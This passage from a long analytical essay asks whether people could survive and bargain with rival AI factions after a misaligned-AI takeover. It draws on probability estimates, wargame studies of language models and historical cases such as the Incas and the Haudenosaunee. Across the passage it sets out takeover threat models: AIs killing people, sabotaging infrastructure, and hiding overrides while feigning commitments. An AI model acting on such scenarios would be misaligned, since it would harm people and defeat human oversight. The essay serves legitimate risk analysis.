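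The obstacle is again verification. People could ask B to check whether A had changed its goals, but B would want to wreck the alliance and might call a genuine commitment fake. A confirmation from B would be stronger evidence than a denial, because it would go against B's interest, unless the two AIs were secretly working together. A third faction with no stake in the war might be a more useful witness.

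People would find it easier to check physical arrangements than code. Before they helped, they could demand that A withdraw its robots from some region and hand over control of the dam that powered its data centres. They could see whether the robots had left and whether the switches at the dam worked. They would find it much harder to rule out a hidden way to override the switches or another source of power. A could also retake the dam after the war, unless people could destroy it first and A still needed it.

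A promise to give back control of the world would be the hardest to guarantee. To keep it, a faction would have to let people shut it down or change its goals, and could then lose everything it had won. A reputation for keeping promises would hardly be worth that much, and a rival strong enough to enforce the promise might prefer to take control itself. People would have to obtain the means to overrule the faction while it still needed their help, and it would probably accept this only if it expected to lose the war otherwise.

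## Whether people would survive until the split and through a new war

An AI faction can only make deals with people who are still alive. A takeover could kill many people before any split, and a war between the victorious AIs could kill many of the survivors.

### How many people a takeover might kill

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on the subject, guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50% of people die in expectation and extinction is about 25% likely. He counts an outcome as extinction only if the takeover leads to everyone's death within 300 years. He also counts people as dead if an AI turns them into extremely different people without their informed consent.

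The largest part of Greenblatt's extinction estimate comes from industrial expansion. AIs that built factories and power plants as fast as possible could boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere, killing people as a by-product. He thinks there is a 25% chance that this kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The takeover could also be deadly, because killing people might make victory more certain or power easier to keep. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. An AI might also actively want to kill people, perhaps because they featured so heavily in its training. He thinks there is an 8% chance that this causes many deaths and a 4% chance that it causes extinction.

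Together, these routes give the 25% chance of extinction, after rounding. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people who die across all cases is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

This average could describe very different situations. If half of all people died in every takeover, about four billion would be left when the AIs split. If everyone died in half of takeovers and nobody in the rest, the average would be the same, but half the time there would be no one to benefit from a split. Linch, a commenter on *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson 2026), thinks the second pattern is closer to the truth, finding a death toll below 5% or above 95% more plausible than one around 35%.

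Extinction is also much harder to cause than mass death. An article in Scientific American points out that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 alive. That many people might get the lowest grade of second chance, which is survival. But they would probably be scattered and short of food, and few would know how to repair anything an AI needed.

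### Why sparing people would be cheap

Greenblatt's estimate of people's odds of survival depends mainly on how little an AI would give up by keeping them alive. An AI that wants to settle the universe loses something by waiting, because cosmic expansion carries galaxies out of reach. To spare people, it would have to slow its industry a little, or pause while it moved them into shelters. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would probably lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources. *quick polls on agi doom*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the loss from a month's delay at about one part in a trillion. Supporting people afterwards would take even less. In the discussion of Hutchinson's essay, the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that all of present civilisation uses about one part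 in 10 trillion of the resources in the solar system.

If these estimates are right, a slight motive could be enough for an AI to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks an AI would be about 85% likely to have one. It might care a little about people, or expect another civilisation that cared about them to reward it for sparing them. But he thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the AI was too impatient, was racing other AIs, or never got round to acting on it. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a slight motive exists and saves people from industrial expansion.

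A billionth could still be a large amount, though. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on life under AI rule, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion, so a billionth of them is four galaxies. An AI that reserved a small fraction of its wealth for minor concerns would easily give up that much, but one that compared a planet of people with everything it could build in four galaxies might not, even if it liked people slightly.

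Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not consider survival a serious possibility. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would take the biosphere's energy as well as the sun's. He adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. He thinks making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

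One commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what is needed to keep that person alive. This is a good answer for a united ruler, but factions at war might not be able to post guards in each other's territory.

MacAskill gives humanity a better than 50% chance, and maybe 80% or more, of surviving past 2100 if AIs disempower it. He argues that only a tiny fraction of the AIs would need to care about people, and only by a tiny amount. His estimate is closer to Greenblatt's than it looks, since Greenblatt's figures imply a 75% chance of survival over a much longer period. It also includes gentler cases in which most people feel fine about losing control. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful about how the survivors would live. It argues that people mistreat farm animals because they want something from them,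 whereas advanced AIs would want nothing from people and could give them a good life using very few resources.

All of these figures are judgments. Greenblatt calls the topic "very speculative", and in a comment on Soares's essay he first put the chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, then lowered it to perhaps 20%. Polls don't help much either. In the one on the Effective Altruism Forum, the median estimate for mass loss of life was 15%, but only 12 people answered, and the question was about what would happen if human-level AI were built, with or without a takeover.

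### Early and late splits

People could do much more with a split that came soon after the AIs' victory than with one that came generations later. A year after a takeover, many of the survivors would still know how to run a power station or a hospital, and some of the equipment would still work. But if the AIs took over this work and nobody trained new technicians, the youngest technicians would be in their sixties after forty years, and after a century people would have to learn from whatever books and machines the AIs had left them. Over the same period, the AIs would probably also come to need less human help.

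Survival also depends on when the split happens. If Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction were spread evenly over 300 years, the risk would be only about 1% per decade, low enough for people to wait for a split. But a rapid industrial expansion would take far less time, so most of the danger would come early. A split during the expansion might interrupt it while billions of people were still alive. By the end of it, everyone would be either dead or living in whatever shelter or reserve the AIs had given them.

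An alliance of AIs could split right after victory, while copies of a single AI might take centuries to split, if they ever did. People therefore have more reason to hope for a split in an alliance.

But an early split has its own dangers. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger fraction of people, because they would find it harder to secure their victory otherwise. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise places the main risk of catastrophe in the period before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. The essay suggests this period could last decades, because AIs might put off building superintelligence that they too would not know how to align.

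On the other hand, Greenblatt notes that AIs might spare people to keep human allies during the transition. Allied AIs that expected to fight each other later would have an extra reason to do this.

### The industrial race

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who commented on Soares's essay, thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, people would be in less danger from a long war but would have little time to take advantage of the fighting.

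Christiano's main concern is that an AI competing with others can lose a lot from a small delay. Growing a few days faster gains almost nothing for AIs as a whole, but it can give one of them a much larger share of the total.

Suppose that two equal factions each double their industrial capacity every year, and that sparing people would delay a faction by a month. A united ruler would lose perhaps a billionth of its eventual resources from the same delay. But if only one of the two factions waited, it would have about 94% of its rival's capacity from then on, and its share of the total would fall from 50% to 48.6%. That loss of 1.4% of the total is about 14 million times what the united ruler would lose. If capacity doubled every month instead, the faction's share would fall to a third, and it might then lose the war and the rest of its resources.

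If both factions waited, neither would fall behind. Two factions that cared slightly about people would therefore agree to slow down, provided that each could verify that the other was complying. Without such an agreement, both might go ahead and destroy the human habitat even though neither wanted to. Greenblatt makes an exception to his argument for this case. He also points out that AIs with no interest in rapid growth would not prevent it merely by abstaining. They would have to reach an agreement with any AIs that wanted to expand quickly, or fight them.

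### Power, water and food

A faction could also kill people by attacking systems that both people and its rival depended on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how electricity, communications, transport, finance, health care and logistics depend on one another, so that a failure in one can disrupt the rest. Spare equipment, emergency services, skilled staff, alternative suppliers and fallback procedures usually contain the damage. After a takeover, though, the AIs might control all of these safeguards, or might have let those that served only people decay.

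Ordinary disasters give some idea of how much depends on electricity. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites research in which water systems relied on the return of power for 89% of their recovery, telecommunications for 93% and hospitals for 77%. It also cites a simulation in which power cuts caused by hurricanes reduced the resilience of drinking-water systems by nearly half. Repairs can be slow even in peacetime. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) mentions an island where less than 20% of the electricity had been restored a month after a disaster.

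A war between AIs might cover the whole planet, so survivors might not get the outside help that an island can get after a hurricane. Each side would have reason to attack a power station again once the other had repaired it. Food would also run short, because cities rely on fuel, refrigeration and long-distance transport to feed people.

Communities with their own supplies would be safer. In another study that the 2025 review cites, small power sources near pumping stations made a water system about 13% more resilient. A village with a well and its own fields might hardly be affected by a grid failure, but it would probably also have little to offer an AI.

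### People as targets

The people most useful to one faction would be the most exposed to deliberate attack by its rivals. Suppose that human workers raise faction A's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Its rival B would gain by spending up to a tenth of all the resources at stake to get rid of them, because removing them would raise B's own chance of winning by 10 points. B might bribe them to change sides, but it would have no reason to if killing them took fewer resources and were more reliable.

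Whether the factions depended on human workers would affect which weapons they used. The Scientific American article concludes that a nuclear war started by an AI would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors, and that a pandemic could plausibly cause extinction. Diseases don't infect AIs, so factions that relied entirely on machines would have little reason to use biological weapons against each other. A faction would have much more reason to use them if its rival depended on human workers, and a disease released to kill those workers could spread to everybody else.

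A faction that cared about people could also endanger them, because its rivals could threaten to attack people unless the faction gave up territory or computing power. Greenblatt mentions threats as one possible motive for an AI to harm people. He thinks AIs are unlikely to actively want to do so, but warns that this could lead to outcomes worse than death. An AI that cared only slightly would be less vulnerable to threats because it would concede little, but it would also do less to protect people.

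People might try to escape by moving to another faction's territory. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* concludes that the worst outcome happens only when people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. War can make an AI short-sighted, and factions at war would close their borders to keep out spies and saboteurs.

### Whether the war might be short

Daniel Kokotajlo has suggested that conflicts between AIs might do little damage. He argues that as human societies became better at coordinating, they also came to fight under more rules, at least some of the time. AIs might continue this trend and fight mainly through manoeuvres, propaganda and hacking. An AI that saw it was bound to lose would quickly give in, and the winner would let it survive with less influence. Perhaps nobody would destroy any property. Kokotajlo offers this as speculation, and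 is more confident that the AIs would find a way to exclude people from whatever deal they reached.

Since war is wasteful, a faction that was bound to lose might prefer to surrender, but only if it trusted the winner to let it survive. If it expected the winner to delete it after it disarmed, it would have little to lose by fighting on and no reason to spare the power stations.

Existing models have shown little sign of giving in quickly in tests. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight options involved some concession, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

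Deadlines made one of the models, GPT-5.2, much more aggressive. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, the highest level it reached in a typical game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. A faction losing ground to a faster-growing rival faces something like a deadline, since its chances get worse every month. However, Payne's games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain part of the difference.

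*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found less consistent behaviour. It tested eight models on 76 scenarios about nuclear escalation, varying the countries and wording, and asked each question five times. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Nearly all of these recommended threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers. Models gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. Behaviour this unstable is a poor basis for predicting what much more advanced AIs would do. The models in both studies were also playing or advising human governments. An AI deciding whether to risk its own destruction might surrender sooner, or might have even less reason to trust the winner.

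If one faction surrendered within an hour, people would escape the war but would be back under a single ruler before they could make an offer to either side. A long war would give them time to bargain, but it would also cut off their power and water and might make them targets.

### Repeated wars

A lasting rivalry gives factions a reason to keep their promises to people, but it could also lead to one war after another. If each war had a 20% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving three wars would be about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and the chance of surviving ten would be about 11%.

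The risk might change from one war to the next. Survivors might move to places that no faction wanted, which would make later wars less dangerous for them. But each war could also deplete the stores, skills and farmland that people would need to survive the next one.

Whether a 51% chance is good or bad depends on what would have happened without the split. If Greenblatt is right, people would have about a 75% chance of avoiding extinction under united AIs, and three wars would make their prospects much worse unless the split also removed some other danger. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, united AIs would almost certainly kill everyone, so a split that stopped them in time would be a large improvement even if three wars followed.

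### One protector or one destroyer

A split could also change the odds that somebody in power cares about people. Suppose there are four factions, and each independently has a 30% chance of caring enough about people to protect them. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, and the chance that all four do is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

If a single faction can keep people safe, the 76% is the relevant figure. MacAskill's argument that only a few AIs need to care depends on the same condition. It would apply if a faction could shelter people in its own territory and the other factions could not reach them or did not think it worth the effort.

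If a single faction can destroy humanity, and any faction that doesn't care about people would do so, people survive only if all four factions care. The relevant figure is then the 0.8% chance that all four do. Greenblatt similarly argues that the more AIs there are still trying to seize power, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass death, for example through a pandemic.

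With a single ruler, both figures would be 30%. The same split could therefore raise people's chances to 76% or reduce them to almost nothing, depending on whether it is easier to protect people or to destroy them.

The second case is too pessimistic if most factions that don't care about people would have no reason to kill them. Suppose each uncaring faction has a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Each of the four then leaves people alive with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93, and all four do so with probability 0.93⁴, or about 75%. An industrial race could raise that 10% sharply, because even factions that aren't hostile to people would be destroying the habitat people need.

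The calculations also assume that the factions' attitudes are independent. Factions made up of copies of one AI would probably have similar attitudes toward people, unless they had split over how to treat them. If all of them cared about people or none did, both probabilities would go back to 30%, and the split would give people no new protector. Allies trained by different developers would be more likely to differ.

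Even a faction that did care could protect people more easily from some dangers than from others. It could defend a valley against a rival's robots, but heat from the rival's factories or a disease released on another continent could still reach the people there. It might have to move them into sealed shelters, and the number it could save would then depend on how many shelters it had built before the war.

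## What history shows about weaker peoples between divided conquerors

Daniel Kokotajlo expects AIs to exclude people from their deals partly because of how colonial powers behaved. European states fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves more or less peacefully. In the Opium Wars and the Boxer Rebellion, rival powers fought on the same side against China. Kokotajlo imagines a prophet who advises a Native American tribe to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the European balance of power. He writes that this advice would have been disastrously wrong, and people who rely on a balance of power among AIs could make the same mistake.

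One reader replied that the powers in these examples never managed to make peace with each other. If AIs had the same difficulty, people might have several chances to benefit from the AIs' quarrels.

The critic who answered Ruthenis in the discussion of *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reads colonial history differently, pointing out that the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, probably in part because of the colonisers they chose as allies. But the United States still forced most of the Cherokee off their land in the 1830s.

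Five centuries of colonial history offer examples to support either view. Four cases that historians have studied in more detail give a better idea of what weaker peoples gained and lost when their conquerors fell out.

### The Incas at Vilcabamba

Manco Inca first helped the Spaniards occupy Cuzco, the Inca capital, and then rebelled. After his siege of the city failed in 1536, he retreated to the mountains and forests of Vilcabamba, where he and his sons ruled a small state until 1572. For much of that state's first decade, the Spaniards were fighting each other. *Vilcabamba and the Fall of the Inca Empire*, by Bauer and colleagues, describes how the Pizarro family executed Diego de Almagro, Francisco Pizarro's former partner, in 1538. Almagro's supporters murdered Francisco Pizarro in 1541, and in 1546 his half-brother Gonzalo led a revolt against the king of Spain and killed the viceroy.

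Their rivalry didn't stop either side from attacking Manco. Almagro ordered the first raid into Vilcabamba, which captured one of Manco's sons and a large hoard of gold and silver. Gonzalo Pizarro led the second in 1539 and searched for over two months without finding Manco. Francisco Pizarro then had Manco's captured wife, Cura Ocllo, tied to a stake and killed with arrows. The two factions didn't need to coordinate, because each wanted Manco gone for its own reasons.

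For about five years after that, the Incas of Vilcabamba had only sporadic contact with the Spaniards. Manco may have used this time to enlarge a settlement deeper in the forest that was harder for raiders to reach. The Spanish civil wars probably helped him by keeping his enemies busy, and Wu hopes a war between AIs would help people in the same way.

Manco tried only once to befriend a Spanish faction, and its members killed him. In 1544 or early 1545, he took in a small group of Spaniards who had fought on the losing side of an uprising. They grew tired of exile and stabbed him during a game, hoping that the Spanish authorities would reward them. His followers killed them before they could leave the province. A defeated AI faction that took refuge with people would face the same temptation to betray them, since the winning faction could offer it far more than people could.

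The Incas got their best terms after the Spaniards had stopped fighting each other. In 1557, Manco's eldest son, Sayri Tupac, left Vilcabamba in exchange for one of the richest estates near Cuzco, but he died about three years later. His brother Titu Cusi Yupanqui negotiated again and signed a treaty in 1566. He accepted Spanish rule, a Spanish overseer and missionaries. In return, the Spaniards gave him an amnesty and agreed that his son would marry the heiress to Sayri Tupac's estate. Historians disagree about whether Titu Cusi was sincere or stalling.

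The Incas' bargaining power in these talks did not come from Spanish divisions. Vilcabamba was hard to invade, and Manco's raids had once been so frequent that the Spaniards founded a new town on the road between Cuzco and Lima. The Inca royal family's submission was also valuable to a government that ruled millions of the family's former subjects.

The treaty lasted only about six years. When Titu Cusi died suddenly, his followers accused a missionary and a secretary of poisoning him and killed both. Inca loyalists later killed a Spanish envoy, which gave Viceroy Francisco de Toledo a justification for invading. Several hundred Spaniards and their Andean allies took Vilcabamba in June 1572, and Toledo had the last Inca ruler, Tupac Amaru, beheaded that September. The officer who had captured Tupac Amaru received permission to marry the heiress and gained the estate through the marriage.

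The conquerors had much local help. Manco's half-brother Paullu supported the first raid. The army of 1572 included many sons of Spanish men and noble Andean women, some of whom profited from the removal of their Inca cousins. Toledo later exempted two Andean peoples, the Cañari and the Chachapoya, from taxes for their part in the victory.

### The Haudenosaunee between France and Britain

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, were a confederacy of five, later six, nations in what is now New York State. They had more to bargain with than the Incas of Vilcabamba because nobody had conquered them yet. They held the land between the French and English colonies, and both empires wanted their furs, their trade routes and their help in war.

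The Haudenosaunee's alliance with the English did little to protect them from the French. Hopkins (2025), in *Iroquoia*, recounts three French invasions during the alliance. In 1687, about 2,000 French soldiers, militiamen and Indigenous allies destroyed the four main towns of the Seneca, the westernmost Haudenosaunee nation. Their commander claimed to have destroyed 1.2 million bushels of corn. The French burned three Mohawk towns in 1693. In 1696 they marched on the Onondaga, who burned their own town before they fled. Haudenosaunee fighters had repeatedly answered English calls to march against the French, but the English never sent help in time.

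The 1696 invasion was also meant to stop the Haudenosaunee from making peace with France's Indigenous allies around the Great Lakes. The French governor feared that peace would lead those allies to sell their furs to the English, and he told his king that only a major attack could prevent it. An AI faction might likewise attack people to stop them from reaching an agreement with people in its own territory.

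In 1701, the Haudenosaunee changed their strategy by making peace with the French and their allies, renewing their alliance with the English, and keeping the right to trade with both. More than thirty nations attended the peace conference in Montréal, according to the Canadian Museum of History, and the Haudenosaunee agreed to remain neutral. Hopkins credits the settlement with more than forty years of relative peace, during which the Haudenosaunee rebuilt their towns.

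They also earned money from the rivalry. Oneida men carried traders' goods across the strip of land between two rivers on the route to the British post at Oswego. When a few colonists offered to do this for less, the Oneida drove them away. This was a small version of the chokepoint in Mohseni's model, and it worked because the Oneida could keep competitors out.

When Britain and France went to war again in 1744, the price of Haudenosaunee help rose. In the summer of 1747, the British paid a Mohawk war leader named Gingegoe £500, in two payments, for prisoners and scalps, some of them children's. New York's whole allotment of presents for the Haudenosaunee in 1755 was £170. British defeats strengthened the Haudenosaunee's position further. After the British lost Fort Oswego in 1756, men demanded cash in advance on top of their daily wages. The Seneca, who had about 1,000 fighters, mostly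 stayed at home but still persuaded the British to build them a fort and send them corn.

The war also badly hurt them. The British had told Mohawk fighters they would serve only as scouts, then put them at the front in the Battle of Lake George in 1755, where they lost several leaders. Men waiting for orders could not hunt, soldiers' animals ate the corn, and British dams and forts ruined fishing places. Smallpox and early frosts made the hunger worse. In December 1758, Oneida and Tuscarora families asked for food from William Johnson, the official in charge of Britain's relations with them. He told them future help would depend on whether their men fought.

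Britain captured Fort Niagara and Québec in 1759 and Montréal in 1760. After that, Hopkins writes, Haudenosaunee men lost the leverage that had let them earn cash and provisions for military service. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, wanted to limit their supply of weapons and ammunition. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Pontiac's War* adds that Amherst forbade gifts to Indigenous nations and sold off their land, and that a war against the British followed. The Haudenosaunee had balanced the two empires against each other for almost sixty years, but most of the benefit disappeared within about two years of France's defeat. Humans who helped one AI faction win would have the same reason to worry about losing their leverage afterward.

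In 1775, Britain, their remaining imperial partner, also split when it went to war with its colonists. DocsTeach's *Six Nations Treaty Proceedings* records that the Six Nations called the conflict a "family affair" and promised to stay out of it. They could not keep this promise. Most of the confederacy's nations sided with Britain, while many Oneida and Tuscarora supported the Americans, and the Haudenosaunee fought a civil war of their own.

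After the war, the new border put Six Nations land under American control. The Mississaugas of the Credit First Nation (2023) wrote in a court filing that Britain bought land from them in what is now Ontario to settle refugees who had supported it, including members of the Six Nations. The Oneida had backed the winners, but they too lost most of their land within a few decades. The choice of ally affected where people lived afterward, but neither choice preserved the confederacy's homeland.

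### Moscow and the Golden Horde

The Golden Horde, a Mongol state, dominated the Russian principalities from the thirteenth century. It mostly ruled through local princes, who paid tribute and received a patent from the khan confirming their right to rule. The khans could therefore play the princes off against each other. In 1327, for example, Khan Uzbeg shifted his support from Tver to Moscow, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Russia Timeline*.

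For about two decades from around 1360, the Horde was close to anarchy. The encyclopedia article *Great Troubles* describes a series of khans deposing and killing each other, while Russian princes stopped travelling to the khan's court and sent envoys instead. The princes also began to settle their disputes without the khans. In 1364, the prince of Suzdal refused one khan's patent for the title of grand prince of Vladimir, the highest rank among the Russian princes, and recognised the prince of Moscow, Dmitri Donskoy, as grand prince instead.

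In 1380, at the Battle of Kulikovo, Dmitri defeated Mamai, a Mongol commander who had seized power in part of the Horde. Gorsky (2025) argues in *The Battle of Kulikovo* that people at the time saw this as the defeat of one usurper's invasion and did not think it had ended foreign rule, though popular history often treats the battle as a war of liberation.

The victory also helped Mamai's rival, Tokhtamysh, who soon eliminated Mamai and reunited much of the Horde. In 1382, Tokhtamysh attacked Moscow, and men from Suzdal helped him capture the city by deception. He burned it and forced Dmitri to accept him as sovereign, and Moscow resumed paying tribute. By beating Mamai, Dmitri had helped end the division in the Horde that had given him his freedom.

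Even so, Moscow kept a political gain from those twenty years. Gorsky explains that Tokhtamysh recognised the grand principality as the hereditary possession of Moscow's princes, which had been Dmitri's main political goal. This made it harder for later khans to give it to a more obedient rival. Moscow used the position to bring other principalities under its control, while the Horde eventually broke up again. Moscow's formal subjection ended in 1480, a century after Kulikovo, according to *Battle of Kulikovo*.

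Of the four cases, only Moscow clearly ended up stronger than its former ruler. This took a century, and Moscow kept its own princes, army and tax collectors throughout. People under AI rule might have none of these, and the AIs would probably gain far more power in a hundred years than people could.

### Congo after Mobutu

In May 1997, a rebel movement led by Laurent-Désiré Kabila overthrew Mobutu Sese Seko, the long-time dictator of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Rwanda, Uganda and other African governments had backed the rebels. Kabila became president, and a Rwandan officer, James Kabarebe, became chief of staff of the new Congolese army. In late July 1998, Kabila ordered his foreign allies to leave. African Arguments' *Africa's Great War Internal Dynamics* describes the order as hasty and meant to catch the Rwandans off guard. The order set off a second, far deadlier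 war that drew in nine governments.

The allies had fought for different reasons. *The Democratic Republic of the Congo armed conflict 1998-2004* (Kapend, Bijak and Hinde, 2020) explains that Rwanda wanted to destroy the forces behind the 1994 genocide, which had fled into Congo, while Uganda and Burundi were pursuing rebels fighting their own governments. Once Mobutu was gone, these aims no longer held the alliance together.

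Different aims do not have to lead to war, though. Verhoeven and Roessler, summarising their research for a book on the conflict in *When Comrades Go to War*, blame the lack of institutions to settle disputes, divide the spoils and balance competing plans for the country. Many of the allies had shared a left-wing political project for years, and relied on that instead of building them. Disagreements and misunderstandings turned into distrust, and the allies were at war within fifteen months of victory.

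Chemouni, who reviewed the book, adds that the allies shared little information and coordinated poorly. He finds the argument compelling overall but thinks Rwanda's security concerns, not ideology, were probably the first cause of the campaign against Mobutu. The explanation fits the theory of commitment problems well, because each side had reason to fear what the other would do with its growing power and nobody could enforce a deal.

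Some Congolese tried to benefit when Rwanda and Uganda became rivals. Each country sent thousands of troops to support rebels against Kabila. *In the balance* (Tamm, 2019), which draws on interviews with former rebel leaders, found that they played the two governments off against each other rather than simply acting as puppets. The sponsors often responded by backing a rival within the rebel group. One of the two main groups, which started with support from both countries, had split into six by 2003. The other, which only Uganda sponsored, stayed together.

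Tamm's theory is that a rebel group splits when outside support divides evenly between its leader and an internal rival. The theory fits all ten cases in the study, including those where no split occurred, but Tamm developed it partly from these cases, so the fit is not an independent test. Still, the theory shows a danger in playing two powerful sponsors off against each other. An AI faction that disliked its human partners' independence could fund their competitors, which might be easier than persuading or attacking the partners themselves.

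### How many people died in Congo

Most of the people who died in the second war had no influence over either side. *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, by the aid organisation International Rescue Committee (IRC), estimates that there were 5.4 million excess deaths between August 1998 and April 2007. Excess deaths are those beyond the number expected without the conflict, including deaths from hunger and disease. About 2.1 million of the 5.4 million came after 2002, the year the IRC considers the war to have formally ended.

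Other estimates are far lower. Kapend and colleagues estimate 1 to 1.9 million for the same period and cite an earlier study that found 0.2 million. The highest estimate is 27 times the lowest.

One reason for the difference is that the IRC drew its first two surveys mainly from war-affected areas in the east and applied the results to the whole country. Another is the baseline, the death rate Congo would have had in peacetime. The IRC assumed 1.5 deaths per 1,000 people per month and found a rate of 2.1 during the conflict, an excess of 0.6. With a baseline of 2.0, the excess would be 0.1.

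Andrew Mack, who directed a research project that reviewed the estimates, told VOA (2010) that the IRC's baseline was much too low. According to HuffPost's *Data Bombshell Crushes Congolese Death Reports*, his project recalculated one of the IRC's lower figures, 2.83 million, with a higher baseline and got 900,000. Congo Research Group's *How many people really died in Congo* (2010) defends the IRC's baseline of 1.5, since government and UNICEF figures from before the war were even lower. The 1984 census gave a rate of 1.3 according to the Congo Research Group, but about 1.6 according to Kapend and colleagues.

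The surviving data can't settle the death toll. But even if it was near one million, the war was a catastrophe for people who had little to do with starting it. The IRC's figure for deaths after 2002, if roughly right, suggests that a settlement between the fighting powers would not immediately make survivors safe.

A power-sharing government took office in July 2003, which Tamm treats as the formal end of the war. The country later adopted a new constitution and held elections. Kapend and colleagues attribute the settlement partly to pressure and sanctions from the United Nations and other outsiders. Armed groups were still active in the east in 2019.

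### What the four cases have in common

| Weaker people | What they could offer or threaten | Length of the opening | Cost of the fighting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incas at Vilcabamba | Raids on a main road, royal submission | About 10 years of Spanish civil wars | Repeated raids; the ruler and his wife killed | Treaty in 1566, conquest in 1572 |
| Haudenosaunee | Furs, trade routes, scouts and fighters | Almost 60 years of balancing two empires | Deaths in battle, lost harvests, hunger | Leverage lost by 1760, homeland under US control after the Revolution |
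| Moscow | Tribute, soldiers, control of other princes | About 20 years | Moscow burned in 1382 | Hereditary title, formal independence in 1480 |
| Congolese | Local forces for rebel leaders; very little for most civilians | About 5 years | Between 0.2 and 5.4 million excess deaths, by different estimates | Power-sharing and elections, continued violence in the east |

History gives some support to both sides of the original dispute. The Spanish factions attacked the Incas even while they were killing each other, as Kokotajlo would expect, but outcomes for the weaker peoples varied a great deal, as Ruthenis's critic would expect. The choice of ally does not explain much of this variation. Moscow and the Haudenosaunee did best while they had their own territory, fighters and leaders, which let them bargain with more than one side. The Haudenosaunee did worse when they depended on the English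 to defend them.

The weaker side also split in every case. Paullu helped the Spaniards hunt his half-brother, men from Suzdal helped to capture Moscow, the Six Nations fought each other after 1775, and the Congolese rebels broke into competing groups. The conquerors did not always have to cause these divisions, because the weaker peoples already had old quarrels and different interests. Survivors of an AI takeover would probably have quarrels and different interests too, and AI factions would be good at finding them.

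### How far the comparison with AI goes

Four hand-picked cases cannot show how often weaker peoples gain when conquerors fall out. They also cannot show how likely conquerors are to fall out, because the conquerors did so in all four. The cases leave out peoples who died out or lost their independence before their conquerors quarrelled, which makes weaker peoples seem to have fared better than they did. Including a war as deadly as Congo's may have the opposite effect and overstate the usual harm. It is also unclear how much the divisions mattered in each case. Vilcabamba's forests might have protected Manco for years even if the Spaniards had been united.

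A more important difference is that the conquerors needed the people they ruled. The Horde lived partly on tribute, and as many as 2,000 people had worked on the estate that the Spaniards offered to the Incas. The less AIs depend on human labour, the less reason people would have to expect such concessions. The historical cases are therefore too optimistic a guide to AI, except perhaps if the split came while the AIs still depended on human workers.

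Conquerors also needed local knowledge. In 1684, a French governor set out to subdue the Seneca with over 1,000 men, but he did not know the route or the climate. Illness and hunger stopped the army before it reached them. Manco escaped two expeditions by walking into the forest. AIs with satellites, drones and their own maps would need no guides, and people would find it much harder to hide. This also makes human prospects worse than the historical cases suggest, although a war that destroyed the satellites could give people back some of this advantage.

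The weaker side could learn from the stronger one. According to TheCollector, a popular history site, Manco's fighters stole Spanish weapons and horses. The Haudenosaunee bought guns and used them against their enemies. People could not learn to think as fast as a superintelligence. They might capture its machines, but a stolen copy of a misaligned AI would still have its own goals, unlike a stolen gun, which works for whoever holds it. This is a strong reason not to expect a recovery like Moscow's.

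People on the conquerors' side sometimes objected to cruelty. The Spanish friar Bartolomé de Las Casas condemned the killing of Cura Ocllo in a book that became famous across Europe. In Congo, outside governments pressed the armies to reach a settlement. After an AI takeover, no outside governments would be left, so people could hope for this kind of help only from an AI faction that cared about them at least slightly.

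Some differences between settlers and AIs are more encouraging. European settlers wanted the same farmland, game and rivers as the people who already lived there, so they often gained what those people lost. AIs would not need to eat, and if they mainly wanted resources in space, they could leave people some land while giving up little. That would make protected autonomy easier to get than it was for the Haudenosaunee, unless the AIs' industry ruined the land anyway.

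AIs might also be better at building the institutions that Mobutu's enemies lacked. If they agreed before they won on how to divide the world and settle disputes, they would be less likely to fight a war like Congo's. But they might not stay divided for sixty years, as Britain and France did, so people would have less time to bargain with them.

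## What the possibility implies for decisions today

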